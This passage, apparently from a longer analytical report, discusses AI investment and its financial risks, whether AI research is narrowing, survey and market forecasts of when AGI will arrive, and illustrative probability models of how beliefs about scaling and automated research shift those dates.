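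OpenAI is in a weaker position because it loses $1.09 for every dollar it earns. It hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in its latest round, but cut its target to $15–20 billion as investors grew more doubtful about AI spending (Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026)).

The counterargument is that revenue is catching up quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. For each dollar it spent on computing, it took in less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 and more than two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. If sales keep growing at anything like this rate, the spending of 2026 could seem modest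 by 2028 rather than reckless.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to about 47 per cent in the third. At 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Supporters risk counting the same money twice. When a business pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computers, both companies record the money as revenue. Suppliers also fund some of the demand themselves. In February 2026, Amazon and Nvidia committed $80 billion to OpenAI, which is a large buyer of computing. Growth in cloud sales is therefore weaker evidence than what ordinary businesses pay for AI tools, which is why Anthropic's customer numbers matter.

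The reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody wants what the companies are selling, but a weaker one to the claim that investment has run ahead of the evidence for AGI, because customers are paying for programming, research and analysis that existing models already do. Those sales can justify buying computers for more of that work, but not the part of the spending that only AGI would repay, and no company has published how large that part is. The risk looks greatest for companies that have borrowed to build, since they have to repay their lenders whether or not AGI arrives on time.

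### If scaling stopped paying

If each increase in computation began to improve models much less, companies would probably cut the largest training runs first and keep the machines that serve paying customers. Orders for new chips could fall within a few quarters, because the technology giants revise their plans every three months. The laboratories would find it harder to cut back. Anthropic, for example, would still owe its $441 billion. If rivals' models became equally good, customers would choose the cheapest, and OpenAI has already cut prices to win business.

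Spending might rise for a while before falling. When returns shrink under a scaling law, the next improvement costs more, and a company might pay for it if it expects that improvement to win the market. But investors would have to keep supplying the money, and judging by share prices in October 2026, their patience seems limited.

The alternatives would gain in relative terms. Researchers would be easier to hire, and idle data centres would be cheap to rent. But a general loss of confidence could reduce funding for every kind of AI, including the new companies, most of which have little or no revenue.

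### If a more data-efficient method appeared

A method that needs much less data, such as a small network that solves puzzles by running many times, might not need less computation. A laboratory using it might spend as much on computers as before and save only on text and practice tasks.

Even if the method did cut computation, spending might not fall. Investors reacted as though it would in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model built on a base model that it said had cost little to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, but the technology giants went on to increase their capital spending. Nairametrics reports that DeepSeek itself was close to raising $12 billion by October 2026.

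Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If the cost of a task falls to a tenth and customers then buy more than ten times as many, total spending goes up. Investment in hardware has kept growing even as better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result. A data-efficient method could add to demand by making AI useful in areas where examples are scarce, such as robotics or rare diseases.

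Demand has limits, though, and a sudden thousandfold saving would differ from the gradual savings of recent years. Companies might need years to find uses for so much spare capacity, and those with large debts might not last that long. The laboratories would also lose some of their advantage over smaller rivals, who could train a good model without hundreds of billions of dollars. Owners of data centres could still rent their machines to these newcomers, unless the new method ran best on different chips, such as ones built for spiking networks. In that case, much of the equipment bought in 2026 would lose its value early.

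## What does the shift imply for when AGI arrives?

More money and researchers probably bring AGI closer, but how much closer depends on what they are working on. If scaling is enough, AGI will arrive considerably sooner because of the past few years' spending. But if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, most of that spending went to other work, and the effect on timing depends on whether a larger, better-funded field finds missing ideas faster.

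### What attention can speed up

Attention affects computation most directly, because investors pay for it. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, the past five years' growth in effective compute would have taken eight years if investment had stayed constant. Investment also pays for researchers who produce some of the improvement in algorithms, so its full effect is probably larger.

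More people can also try more ideas. Suppose a hundred teams each have a 1 per cent chance a year of finding a missing method. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 63 per cent if they all try different ideas, but only 1 per cent if they all try the same one.

Competition pushes laboratories to pursue the same hunch. *Transformer* describes how Google's two AI laboratories rushed to catch up after OpenAI turned the transformer, a Google invention, into ChatGPT, although DeepMind's most famous early work had been in reinforcement learning. The race probably made Google faster at building language models and left it less time for other work.

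Ideas also tend to get harder to find. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, the field has to keep growing just to maintain its pace.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) explain in *A narrowing of AI research?* how a field can settle on one method too early. A popular method attracts tools, trained people and hardware, which make it more attractive still. Deep learning became practical partly by luck, because engineers had already developed the graphics chips it needed for use in video games. Too few researchers work on unfashionable alternatives, because they bear the whole burden of keeping them alive, while everyone benefits from those alternatives if the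 popular method fails.

To look for signs of this, Klinger and colleagues sorted AI papers from a public preprint site by topic and measured how varied the topics were. Variety had stagnated in recent years. (Pictet's *Is AI running out of steam?*, which gives the sample as 110,000 papers, says variety declined, but the co-author it quotes and the summary in OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* both say "stagnating".) Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than the rest and had more influence. They concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and dealt less with other methods, health and the social effects of AI.

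That study predates ChatGPT. A more recent one, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared the technical terms in pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer-science papers grew steadily more alike, while physics and mathematics papers did not. The trend started long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. The researchers attribute the growing similarity to computer scientists gathering around deep learning and generative AI.

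This doesn't necessarily mean that AI researchers are trying fewer approaches. When a database specialist starts using neural networks, computer science becomes more uniform even though no AI researcher has abandoned an approach. Standardised text and structure may also explain part of the trend. An apparent narrowing in biomedicine mostly disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases about licences and authors' roles. Computer-science papers have also adopted a common structure, but Bekkerman and colleagues report no such correction for them. Still, *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which covers AI alone, finds that deep learning has grown rapidly since about 2012 and suggests that it has overshadowed other topics.

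Researchers moving into companies may add to the narrowing. MIT Media Lab describes research finding that industry is overtaking academia in published AI work while the range of fields represented has declined. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, young and highly cited scholars are the most likely to move, and their papers tend to become less novel and influential afterwards. But companies may be keeping their best work secret, so published papers could make these researchers look less inventive than they are.

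The diversity of research approaches is one of the 17 topics in AAAI's 2025 report, and the report's survey gives some idea of why members worry about it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports that 90 per cent of respondents thought the gap between public perception and reality was hindering research, and that 74 per cent of those said hype drives the direction of research. Only about 170 people answered this part of the survey, so the 74 per cent amounts to roughly a hundred people.

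Some signs point to the opposite trend. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quotes complaints about a monopoly of neural networks but also reports that papers on neurosymbolic AI have multiplied since about 2021. At an event that the Computing Community Consortium wrote up, the philosopher David Danks said the papers at a recent major AI conference were much more varied than in earlier years.

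Measures of variety also track the share of researchers working on each approach, but the chance of finding a missing idea depends more on how many people are looking. If a field grows fivefold while the share working on alternatives halves, the number of people working on alternatives still rises to two and a half times what it was. Narrowing on this scale would waste some of the field's growth, but the search for new ideas would be no worse off than in 2013.

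*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that the dominance of language models is slowing progress. It claims that their errors grow exponentially with the length of their output, which makes them unreliable on long tasks. This is hard to reconcile with METR's time horizons, which rose from four minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years. A more varied field might have made faster progress, but nobody can test that, and if scaling turns out to be enough, the focus on language models will have made AGI arrive sooner.

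### Current forecasts

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast public questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Its figures below come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026.

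| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
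| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a Turing test, a school exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a long Turing test, programming and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
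| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |

The institute's 2050 date is the midpoint only of the cases in which AGI exists by 2100, which its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. When the other 20 per cent is included, AGI must reach an even chance of existing later than 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

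In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If serious self-improvement begins with three-month tasks, towards the upper end of the team's range, systems would need to handle jobs of about 500 working hours, which is five doublings from the 16 hours METR measured in March 2026. At that rate, they would complete such jobs half the time by about the end of 2027 or early 2028. This calculation uses the team's assumptions but is not its forecast, and requiring greater reliability would push the date back.

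The median forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey for machines that can do every task is 2047, seven years later than the 2040 of Müller and Bostrom's poll. The earlier poll's target was a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person, which falls far short of one that can do every task better and more cheaply than anybody. Even two groups that agreed exactly about technology should give a later date for the harder target, so the gap doesn't show that a decade of rapid progress made researchers more pessimistic. The samples also differ, since AGI enthusiasts supplied 42 per cent of the replies to the earlier poll, while AI Impacts draws on conference authors in general.

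The same people also give different dates when the wording changes. AI Impacts' respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every occupation, although occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. But respondents were told to judge feasibility, not adoption, so much of the gap must come from how people think about the two phrases. The review also notes that framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

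Comparing forecasts within a survey series is more reliable than comparing them across series. AI Impacts' forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, with ChatGPT released in between. The review reports that Metaculus forecasters have cut their expected wait from 50 years to about five, even for questions that require robotics. The trend toward earlier dates is clear enough, but a seven-year difference between surveys that asked different questions is weak evidence.

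### How the route sets the date

An invented illustration shows how far beliefs about the route can move the date. Let p be the probability that scaling existing methods is enough. If it is, AGI arrives at some point between the start of 2027 and the end of 2034, with every date equally likely. If it isn't, AGI needs a missing idea, which researchers have a 3 per cent chance of finding in each year from 2027, and AGI follows at once. After t years, up to eight, the chance that AGI has arrived is

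p × t/8 + (1 − p) × (1 − 0.97^t)

From then on, the first term stays at p.

| Chance that scaling is enough | AGI by the end of 2030 | AGI by the end of 2034 | AGI by the end of 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42% | 84% | 90% | 2031 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 61% | 76% | 2033 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 29% | 57% | 2046 |

None of these numbers is a measurement, but two people who accept the same facts about chips, spending and research can differ by 15 years because one thinks scaling will probably work and the other doesn't. Demis Hassabis belongs near the middle row because he gives even odds that an idea is missing. The median date changes little when the probability that scaling works falls from 0.8 to 0.5, since scaling alone still accounts for most of the probability needed to reach one half. It changes a lot between 0.5 and 0.1, because most of that probability then has to come from the slow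 search for an idea.

The value of extra attention to alternatives also depends on p. Suppose more work on them doubled the rate of discovery to 6 per cent a year. With p at 0.1, the median would move ten years earlier, to 2036. With p at 0.8, it would move only about three months earlier. If narrowing instead halved the rate to 1.5 per cent, the sceptic's median would slip to about 2065, while the median for a believer in scaling would barely change. People who doubt scaling therefore have much more reason to worry about research narrowing.

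### If computation stops growing so fast

Some forecasters think that if AGI doesn't arrive by the early 2030s, it will probably take much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Developers are making one-time gains, such as those from raising spending on a training run from millions of dollars to billions. When spending reaches the limit of what companies or countries can afford, progress will slow towards the rate at which chips and algorithms improve.

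Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, but suppose, again with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase has a 5 per cent chance of being the one that produces AGI. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, the chance of AGI is 5 per cent a year. If investment stops growing and the rate drops to 4.5-fold a year, the chance falls to about 3.3 per cent. If the shortage of computation also slowed the improvement of algorithms to 1.5-fold a year, the chance would fall below 2 per cent.

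The two-route illustration shows a sharper version of this. With p at 0.5, the chance of AGI arriving during 2034, if it hasn't already, is about 16 per cent. In 2035 it is 3 per cent, because eight years without success have ruled scaling out. Real evidence would never be so clear-cut, but someone who expects scaling to work should still become less confident with each year that computation grows and AGI doesn't arrive.

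The argument is weaker if AGI needs a new idea. The yearly chance of finding one depends on how many people are looking and how large their computers are, and neither has to shrink when growth slows. Experiments would also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the same AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so a university could repeat work that only the largest companies can do now.

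However, a slowdown might also reduce the number of researchers. According to AAAI's report, AI has gone through several "winters" after inflated promises. If investors lost confidence, many people working on alternatives could lose their funding too, and discoveries could slow just when the field depended on them most.

### Could AI find the missing idea?

Scaling and the missing idea may be connected, although the illustration treats them as separate routes. Transformer notes speculation that AI does need a new paradigm, but that humans may not have to find it themselves. Scaled systems would then lead to AGI even if they could never become AGI themselves. If automated researchers raised the yearly chance of finding the missing idea from 3 to 15 per cent starting in 2030, the median would move from 2046 to 2033 with p at 0.1.

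Some of the evidence from 2026 is impressive. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR later attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research.

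Both companies' claims have limits. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised Claude. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. In a small independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

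If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took people as long as before, the project would still take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. The speed-up would be twofold at 50 per cent and tenfold at 90 per cent, so most of the gain would come as AI approached doing all the work. This calculation leaves out the help that AI gives people with their own part of the work, and the time they spend checking AI's part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure is about half that threshold, though AI leading a task under supervision may not count as automating it.

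The kind of idea that is missing also matters. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements that include faster ways of multiplying matrices, better chip circuits and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. AI systems do best at this kind of search, where they can try thousands of possibilities and score each one. They might therefore be well suited to finding ways to learn from little data. A researcher, human or automated, can train a small model on 100 million words and measure what it has learned, although a method that works at that size may fail in a larger model. Choosing which problems are worth solving has no such score, so automated researchers would have much less to guide them.

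Even a successful automated researcher might not produce runaway progress. It could start a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. If the first step took 12 months and each later one took 80 per cent as long as the one before, an unlimited number of steps would in theory fit into five years. But if ideas got harder faster than the researchers improved, each step would take longer than the last. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and practical limits to eventually end any such acceleration, but say that nobody knows when those limits would take effect.

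Automated research is therefore a good reason to expect a missing idea to be found sooner than the history of human research alone suggests, but less clearly a reason to expect it within a few years. Most of the reported gains so far are in work that people had already defined, and finding a missing idea may require noticing a problem that nobody has defined.

### Is attention evidence that AGI is near?

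*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats investment as partly informative, because investors are risking their own money. It also says that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. The evidence could therefore become circular. A forecaster might bring her date forward because companies are spending more, while companies spend more because forecasters have brought their dates forward. Each increase in spending can then look like new evidence that AGI will arrive sooner, even when nobody has learned anything about the technology.

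The review also argues that the shift to earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and computing models. But these methods are only partly independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The people who answer surveys have seen METR's graph, and volunteers on Metaculus can read the surveys.

Forecasts have influenced what people build. Shane Legg has said that he came to expect AGI by about 2028 after reading, in the early 2000s, a book by Ray Kurzweil that extrapolated the growth of computing. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. If AGI arrives around 2028, Kurzweil's extrapolation will have helped to bring it about as well as predicting it. A forecast can also make its own outcome less likely, for instance by alarming a government into restricting large training runs.

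The attention came from working systems as well as forecasts. Much of the rush of companies and money followed ChatGPT, when people could see what the systems did, and customers now pay for work that the models already do. Henry Kautz, who chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on trustworthiness, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems because their perception is a year or two behind.

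Useful products would attract attention whether or not AGI was near, so a boom in attention is limited evidence that it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI is less than ten years away. She judges that a boom like the present one had a 90 per cent chance of happening if AGI is that close, and a 60 per cent chance if it is not. Learning of the boom should raise her estimate from 30 per cent to about 39. The increase should be even smaller if she has already taken account of what the models can do, since that caused much of the boom.
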